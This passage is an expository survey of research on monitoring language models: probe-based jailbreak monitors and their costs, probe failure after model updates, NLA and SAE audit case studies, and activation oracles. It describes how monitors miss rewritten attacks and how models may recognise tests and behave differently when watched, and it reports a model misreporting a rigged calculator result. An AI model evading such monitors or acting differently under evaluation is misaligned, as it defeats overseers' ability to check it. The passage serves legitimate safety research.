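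The weighted error counts false alarms on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By that measure, Flash does slightly better than the selected probe, although one of the paper's captions describes the probes as better than language models. The error bars are wide, so the two are probably best described as comparable. Combining them gave the best results. The probe handles the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

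Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from their own. The search also independently found one of their main ideas, using the highest token scores instead of an average. This fits Sutton's view that search catches up with human insight, although here it produced a better specialised tool rather than a general decoder.

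Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes detected prompts about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that includes a probe and checks the reply as the model writes it, as well as the prompt.

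This makes training harder, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to judge an unfinished one. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to find the opening suspicious. If $z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$ before it becomes a probability, the researchers average it over the last $M=16$ tokens and weight the loss towards the highest averages:

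$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

BCE is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary probe. If the average is −4 at a token in the opening and +3 at a later token, the opening token gets less than a thousandth of the later one's weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

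In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

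| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe system clearly requires less computation. The gain in security is less certain, because the last three rates are based on two, five and one vulnerabilities. The probe system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. However, the probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of the text classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a text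 classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Google's results support this only for some attacks. On known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%, but on attacks rewritten as narratives, the probe missed twice as many as Flash. Anthropic had warned in its 2025 study that attacks aimed directly at a probe might succeed more often, partly because the probe is built into the model under attack.

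*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, notes how similar the two companies' designs are. The designs are not fully independent, since Kramár and colleagues took the moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study, which had also tried placing a probe that needs little compute in front of a classifier that needs much more.

### When the monitored model changes

Developers keep updating a model while a probe is in daily use, for example by fine-tuning the model or storing its weights less precisely, but the probe and its alarm threshold stay the same. Benchmarks rarely include this problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) benchmarks it with four safety monitors on two models and 12 kinds of update.

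*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that harmless updates can change the false alarm rate substantially while the AUROC hardly moves. For illustration, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At threshold $\tau$, the false alarm rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

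If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean $\mu=0$ and standard deviation $\sigma=1$, an alarm threshold of $\tau=3.09$ flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. If an update raises every score by 0.5, including those of harmful prompts, the AUROC stays the same but the false alarm rate rises to almost five in 1,000. A developer who checked only the AUROC would miss the increase. Running a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model to estimate the new rate takes little work, and it caught most of the damaging updates.

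### What auditors use SAEs and decoders for

Before releasing a model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles and SAE features among the tools tried in the alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic researchers used an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE had latents labelled "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers estimated which latents influenced the output.

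In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used a decoder and an SAE together. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a calculator tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations with an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. They then traced how SAE latents influenced the answer and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91, already active on the original question, had more influence than one for the tool's 92.

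### The model that answered in Russian

The best-documented success of an NLA concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, an English-speaking user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

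Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations that switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language at each point. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to keep representing the user as a native speaker of another language.

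Since this happened without any plausible cue, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a writer's native language from faint traces in English text. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

The NLA's hint therefore led to a finding that anyone with the data could check, which makes it much better evidence than a plausible description alone. But the finding doesn't show that the faulty data caused the switching. Retraining the model without those data would show whether they did.

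### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Developers learn little from a safety test if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Models sometimes state in their output that they may be in a test, but they may also represent this internally without stating it. During the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions. According to the model's system card, this may be because the model behaves worse in real use than in tests, or because recognising tests is part of how it recognises misuse. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the card, suggests that it shouldn't be so difficult to find out which.

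Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure unspoken suspicion of being evaluated. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and a grader model checked the NLA's description of each token for signs that the tested model knew it was being evaluated. A transcript counted as positive if at least one description showed such signs. More than 5% of transcripts were positive on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Among ordinary coding transcripts, 2 of 50 (4%) were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

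The any-of-50 rule makes these rates sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly accepts a fraction $p$ of descriptions, independently of one another, it flags a share

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{50}$$

of innocent transcripts. That is about 5% for $p=0.001$ and 39% for $p=0.01$. Two of the researchers agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 descriptions, which is too small a sample to distinguish these error rates. The low rates on ordinary traffic are more reassuring, although 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate above 10%. Benchmark questions may also produce more false alarms than chat, because the grader counts a description such as "GPQA-style question" as awareness. A model can recognise the format of an exam question without believing that someone is testing it.

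The model's beliefs can't be checked directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect them. On six evaluations, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measured awareness rose and fell accordingly. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's suspicion, but it doesn't show that the model suspects a test 26% of the time. The researchers advise using the figures only for comparisons.

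In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected the model's suspicion less often than the model voiced it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words in which the model stated it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might also detect unspoken suspicion. They had most of what they needed to try one. They made their steering vectors by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt announcing a test, which is also how to build a difference-of-means probe. Scoring the same 50 tokens with such a probe would have shown whether the NLA, which takes far more compute, added anything.

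### Confabulated details

Confabulation is a bigger problem in an audit, where a false detail could mislead the investigators. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes and repeated claims over single details, and they also look for confirmation from another method.

The rules about themes and repetition both held on average when individual claims from descriptions of ordinary text were checked against that text. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of this kind may not reduce it.

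The rules are harder to defend for claims about what the model is thinking, because there is no text to check these claims against. Repetition may also be weaker evidence that such a claim is true, because the same verbalizer reads very similar activations at neighbouring tokens and could repeat the same mistake.

A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's own activation $h$:

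$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. After the edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description must have captured something about the reward that the model was using. But this was a toy problem, and the original behaviour didn't reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

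### Could auditors have guessed the causes?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that none of the tools helped predict natural behaviour. They also object that, in system cards, developers apply interpretability tools mostly to questions whose answers nobody knows, so it is hard to say how far to trust the results. Supporters often reply that a tool only has to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means.

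To test that reply, they took four published NLA case studies and described each behaviour without giving its cause. They asked two models, both trained before the NLA paper came out, for their five best explanations, ten times each. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three explanations.

| Behaviour | Published cause | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
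| Answers English prompts in another language | Mismatched translations in the training data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a wrong tool result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps giving an answer it has calculated to be wrong | Memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

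The test is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. Earlier research had also reported that models plan rhymes, so the models may have read about it. Still, an auditor could have got the idea of mismatched translations by asking a chatbot. The NLA may have saved time by making one guess look worth pursuing before anyone searched the training data, but that is help with choosing between hypotheses, the skill that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested. They also note that auditors already suspect evaluation awareness before they start, so there too an NLA supports an existing idea. They see more promise in scanning large numbers of transcripts for oddities that nobody has noticed.

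Cost currently limits this use of NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, but they think SAEs and linear probes might scale to that kind of work.

### Why adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison

A company's decision to use a tool shows that its staff find it useful, but not how well they would have done without it. The Opus 4.6 auditors had NLAs, SAEs, activation oracles, the training data and the model, and nobody investigated the Russian replies with one of these removed. Published case studies are mostly successes, and without a count of the false leads NLAs produced, readers can't work out how often NLA hints are right. The companies are also evaluating tools that their own researchers invented.

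*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique of a later card, adds that most evaluators come from the same model family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The concern also applies to NLAs, since the verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes and other Claude models check its claims.

The evidence for deployed probes is stronger, because both companies compared the probes' error rates with those of text classifiers and other probes. But neither company reports trying an SAE or a language decoder as a live monitor, so the adoption of probes is weak evidence of how accurate those tools would be at the same job.

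In Anthropic's auditing game, agents won more often with an NLA than without one. The case studies lack such a comparison, but the game used an artificial model. A developer could run a similar trial on real problems. Whenever a model in training behaved oddly, the developer could give an NLA to a random half of the investigators, record how long each investigator took to propose a cause, and later retrain the model to check which proposals were right.

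## Experiments that vary the amount of training

Researchers have varied the amount of training given to activation oracles, NLAs and predictive concept decoders, which bears on the prediction that such decoders will improve steadily. More training generally helped, but the experiments covered only a narrow range of training amounts, and training scores improved more reliably than the results people care about.

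### More tasks for activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues compared four stages of training: no training, system prompts only, system prompts and classification, and the full mixture with context prediction. They tested twelve combinations of model and task, including secret-keeping models, PersonaQA and the held-out classification datasets. The full mixture scored highest in ten of them and was within the margin of error of the best score in the other two.

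Each stage added new kinds of task and more examples at once, so either could explain the gains. To separate them, the researchers ran a control on Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | Examples | Share from context prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and classification | 400,000 | None | Lowest on most tests |
| All three tasks, cut to the same size | 400,000 | 60% | Better on most tests |
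| All three tasks | About 1 million | 60% | Best overall |

The smaller three-task mixture had about 160,000 questions with supervised answers, fewer than half as many as the first mixture, but training on it gave better results on most tests. Variety therefore helped even without extra data, and the last row shows that more data helped too. These comparisons are the cleanest evidence for steady improvement, but they cover one model, one added task and a 2.5-fold increase in data.

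*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes the oracles' tendency toward text inversion to context prediction. The gains on Taboo and PersonaQA, where text inversion is of little help, are therefore more convincing than those on the classification datasets. On Qwen3-8B, the gains on Taboo and PersonaQA were also among the largest.

Broader training didn't always matter, as the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle's results on PersonaQA showed. On the three secret-keeping tests, a decoder trained only on system prompts was already within the standard error of the best white-box baselines. Feeding in the activations after the second layer instead of the first raised its score on the encoded instructions by 11%, so a small engineering choice can matter as much as a new dataset. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training oracles to interpret SAE latents, but the results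 were too mixed to justify the added complexity. They chose the three tasks in the final mixture partly because those tasks worked.

Limited compute doesn't explain why the curves stop at a million examples, since even the 70B oracle took only 90 GPU-hours to train. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that training took about 36 hours on a single B200 for a 27B model. That model has an unusual architecture, and the original settings put trainable weights in only a quarter of the layers that carry information between tokens. As a result, the loss stayed too high until the recipe was adapted.

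*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also found consistent improvement as the number of question-and-answer pairs grew, but tested no more than 951,000. Good questions about activations are much harder to produce than context-prediction examples, which could be generated in far larger numbers with little effort.

### Better oracles from the same amount of data

Bauer and colleagues used 50 million training tokens in every run, slightly fewer than the original oracles received, and varied the data and the way activations enter the oracle. They measured the effect with AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes Taboo, PersonaQA and several tasks on which earlier oracles had failed. The overall score is adjusted so that guessing scores about zero.

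| Change | Gain in AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions in place of those about system prompts | 0.066 |
| Context prediction on the model's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.030 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Activations from five neighbouring layers | 0.05 |
| Stronger injection of the activations | Small |
| Full recipe | 0.191 (from 0.244 to 0.435) |

The new questions made the largest difference. The old ones were often about details of a complicated prompt that the activations might not contain, which could teach an oracle to guess. For the new set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

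With the full recipe, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains marginal in capability and substantial in usability. They designed both the recipe and the benchmark to address the same complaints, so AObench may overstate the recipe's benefits. One test provides stronger evidence. It gives the oracle activations from identical words that followed different earlier text, and checks whether the answers differ. An oracle that recovers only those words would fail this test, and the new recipe did considerably better on it.

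These improvements came from human judgment about data and layers, with no increase in training, which suggests that better questions currently help more than longer runs. This doesn't contradict Sutton, who objects to building in conclusions about a subject, because a better question doesn't dictate what an activation looks like. The researchers saw most of the improvement on their tests within the first tenth of training. They report that the loss on context prediction follows a very strong scaling law, but an oracle can lower that loss by learning surface statistics that help with nothing else.

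Bauer and colleagues tried using more computation for reinforcement learning, but some scores improved while others got worse, and they couldn't get a judge model to distinguish good answers from bad ones reliably. Training oracles on narrow tasks worked better. These oracles usually matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. However, the narrow training made them specialised tools, as probes are, so the result provides little evidence about whether a general decoder can match a probe.

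Extra computation can also be used when running an oracle. On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word from one activation 46.6% of the time. The researchers also sampled ten answers per case and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met this threshold, but 94.3% of the accepted answers were right. An auditor could treat low agreement as a sign that the oracle is guessing, but this won't catch an oracle that makes the same mistake every time, as Bersia and Gaintseva's retrained oracles might.

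### What improves as an NLA trains

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's fraction of variance explained grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps $t$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}(t) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln t$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for one training run, so each equal gain in FVE requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. The line must eventually bend, because FVE can't exceed 1. In a made-up run that rose from 0.35 at step 10 to 0.70 at step 1,000, each tenfold increase in steps would add 0.175. If the line continued, reconstruction would be perfect after about 52,000 steps, but a description of a few paragraphs is unlikely to achieve that.

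The researchers also scored the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on classification. A language model that read the input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the improvement could come from better text inversion.

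Opus 4.6 also had a lower FVE than the two Haiku models throughout, yet its NLA did best on four of the five tasks. The comparison is hard to interpret because the target models and training budgets differed, but it shows that a higher FVE doesn't guarantee better descriptions across models.

As FVE rose, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat and the writing got steadily worse, because the objective doesn't reward good prose. Training longer with the same objective could therefore produce descriptions that contain more information but are harder to read and no more reliable.

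A worse possibility is that the two halves of the NLA develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These edits lowered FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow with training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE much more, and this effect may have grown late in training. But those edits also remove content, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

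### Predictive concept decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* tests fairly directly whether sparsity worsens a decoder's performance by comparing decoders with and without a sparse dictionary in front of them.

For an activation $a$, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction for one concept. TopK keeps the 16 largest values, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns them into a vector for the decoder. The formula is almost the same as that of a top-$k$ SAE, but an SAE is trained to rebuild the activation, while this encoder is trained to help the decoder predict the text that follows.

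The researchers train the encoder and decoder together on this prediction task. In the second stage, they train only the decoder, on a mix of more web text and the questions about what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has assumed about a user. They include the web text so that the decoder retains what it learned in the first stage. They hold out questions about gender and age for testing. The encoder never receives the question, so its selection of 16 concepts can't depend on the question.

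In one test, a hidden system message implies that the user is male, and the user asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder gets concepts only from the user's message, and two of the active ones are labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Neither name appears in the message, so the labels give a reader a vague clue about what the model has assumed.

#### How the dictionary changes with data

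The researchers trained versions on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. The decoder's prediction loss fell steadily as training increased. The dictionary's labels also became better at predicting where concepts were active, and single concepts became better at separating users by attributes, but both improvements began to level off beyond 100 million tokens. Even these gains required an extra training term to revive unused concepts. Without it, nearly a third of the dictionary had gone inactive in the 72-million-token run.

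SAEs trained on the same text did worse than the predictive encoder on these measures below 36 million tokens. With more data, SAEs that allowed 50 active latents overtook it. To find out why, the researchers trained another kind of SAE to preserve the language model's predictions instead of its activations, but it levelled off as well.

The likely cause of the plateau is therefore the prediction objective, since ordinary SAEs have the same sparse linear form and kept improving. The researchers suggest that prediction may be too easy to keep providing a useful signal. This counts somewhat against the bitter-lesson argument, because the end-to-end objective it favours stopped helping sooner than plain reconstruction did. But the comparison measures the quality of the dictionary, and improving the dictionary does not necessarily improve the answers.

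#### With and without the dictionary

The main baseline for question answering was a LatentQA decoder with the same architecture but access to the whole activation. The predictive concept decoder did worse than this baseline after little pretraining, but about as well after 36 million tokens or more. A version with a frozen ordinary SAE as its encoder did poorly. On the held-out attributes, passing everything through 16 concepts therefore had little effect on performance, provided that the dictionary and the decoder had trained together. It did reduce performance on some more complex tasks.

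If a hybrid kept up with unrestricted decoders on hard tasks, it would weaken the case against building in human assumptions, because researchers would have fixed the form of the dictionary by hand and let training fill it in without hurting performance. The result would not justify using SAEs as developers usually train them, since the frozen SAE did so badly. The hybrid also changes what the dictionary is for, unlike the SAE improvements that barely helped probing.

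The hybrid would also let an auditor trace an answer to a short list of concepts, which an ordinary oracle doesn't allow. For example, Llama's stated reason for refusing a harmful request is usually the user's safety. The decoder's explanation was legal liability instead, and the researchers found that concepts about liability were active. This makes the decoder's answer more credible, but showing that liability caused the refusal would require intervening on the model.

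The results so far fit Sutton's view fairly well, since the dictionary's built-in structure reduces performance only a little on a simple task and more on harder ones. The deciding experiment would measure the performance gap between decoders with and without the dictionary on a hard task at several training budgets. If the gap shrank as training increased, better training could eliminate it, but if the gap grew, that would indicate the kind of plateau Sutton describes.

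### A retrieval agent that trains no decoder

Balasubramanian and Feizi ask whether training an SAE or an oracle extracts anything that isn't already in its training data. They compare both tools to a lossy database, because training compresses a large collection of activations and texts into a dictionary or a set of weights. A subject the collection covered badly stays missing until someone retrains the tool. Their alternative, HARP, keeps the collection and searches it, as in their Taboo tests.

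To list the concepts in an activation $a$, the agent looks for a theme in the texts it retrieves. If many are about music, it averages the relevant activations to get a direction $u$ of length one and removes that direction:

$$a' = a - (u^\top a)\,u$$

It then searches again with $a'$, which may bring up texts about musicians or radio charts that the broader theme had hidden. The directions it finds also work as linear probes, so anyone can check them independently of the agent's explanation.

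The researchers tested HARP on 200-document samples of congressional bill summaries and short Wikipedia passages. Each tool had to name five main concepts from the average activation of a passage. HARP covered more of the content than the SAE or the oracle, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. Near-duplicates made up 24% of the oracle's concepts for bills and 31% for Wikipedia passages, compared with about 10% or less for the other tools. HARP's AUROC for detecting a given concept among closely related texts was 0.10 higher than the oracle's. HARP's collection was far smaller than the roughly one billion activations used to train the SAE.

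This test suits retrieval because the concepts are in the passage and finding similar passages is most of the task. The oracle had to read averages over whole passages, which its training didn't include. HARP did badly on the bills at first because its collection contained few legal texts, so the researchers added some. Being able to fix the problem this way is a real advantage of retrieval, but the SAE and the oracle got no similar help. The Taboo secrets are a harder test, and a single lookup did almost as well as the oracle on them.

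HARP doesn't clearly contradict the bitter lesson either. It uses search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and a general language model to interpret what it finds. More documents should also improve the results. But its tools are built on the assumption that concepts are directions, and people write separate instructions for each kind of task.

HARP would be a useful control for future training curves. Researchers could give a retrieval agent the same data as the decoder at every step. If both improved at the same rate, the decoder's gains might come only from having more texts to draw on. A growing lead for the decoder would be much better evidence that it learns something about the model from training.

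### Training an observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) also uses large-scale training, but without a separate decoder. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant, and trained it to answer questions about the assistant. They got the correct answers by giving the assistant a hidden instruction or by sampling its behaviour, so they didn't need to know what its activations contained.

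The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 across five kinds of test, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. A different model reading the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. The oracle came from a newer project, *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which Transluce's *Research* page lists in August 2026.

The observer's AUROC rose with the logarithm of the number of training examples, at least at first. More varied training data also raised it, from 0.878 with predictions of behaviour alone and 0.890 with hidden instructions alone to 0.904 with an equal mix of the two.

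The observer has access to the whole conversation and the model's own computation, so its lead over the oracle doesn't come from training alone. Two outside models trained on the same examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that access to the assistant's internals matters. But the outside monitor without this training did much better than either, so the training may have suited those two models badly. The study also didn't test models with planted hidden objectives, which might be hidden from the observer too because it shares the model's weights. If the result holds up, the best method for overseeing models could come from general training and not involve activation decoders.

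### How far the curves can be extended

The oracle data grew 16-fold, from 64,000 examples to about a million, but only the last 2.5-fold step kept the mixture of tasks the same. The data for predictive concept decoders grew eightfold, and the dictionary began to level off during the final doubling. Each NLA curve follows a single run. None of these experiments varies the decoder's size while keeping the target model fixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles of several sizes, but each one read a different model.

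*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan for a much larger test. Transluce wants to train a model on a large and varied set of experiments on another model, then use reinforcement learning on oversight tasks with checkable answers, and finally teach it to answer questions in ordinary language.

Extending today's curves to a project of that size assumes that practical scores will keep tracking training scores, although the two already diverge for context prediction and the concept dictionary. It also assumes that more good questions are as easy to get as more web text, and that the activations contain the answers. If a model doesn't represent why it will change its answer, a decoder can't learn to read the reason from the activations, however long it trains.

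Experiments on the model could ease the shortage of good questions, because they produce new answers automatically. The introspective observer provides a small early test. Its reinforcement learning stage used edited prompts from the CHIVE method, along with multiple-choice questions about the assistant's behaviour. This training raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. A larger outside model reading the transcript scored 0.822, and the observer still scored higher without reasoning than with it.
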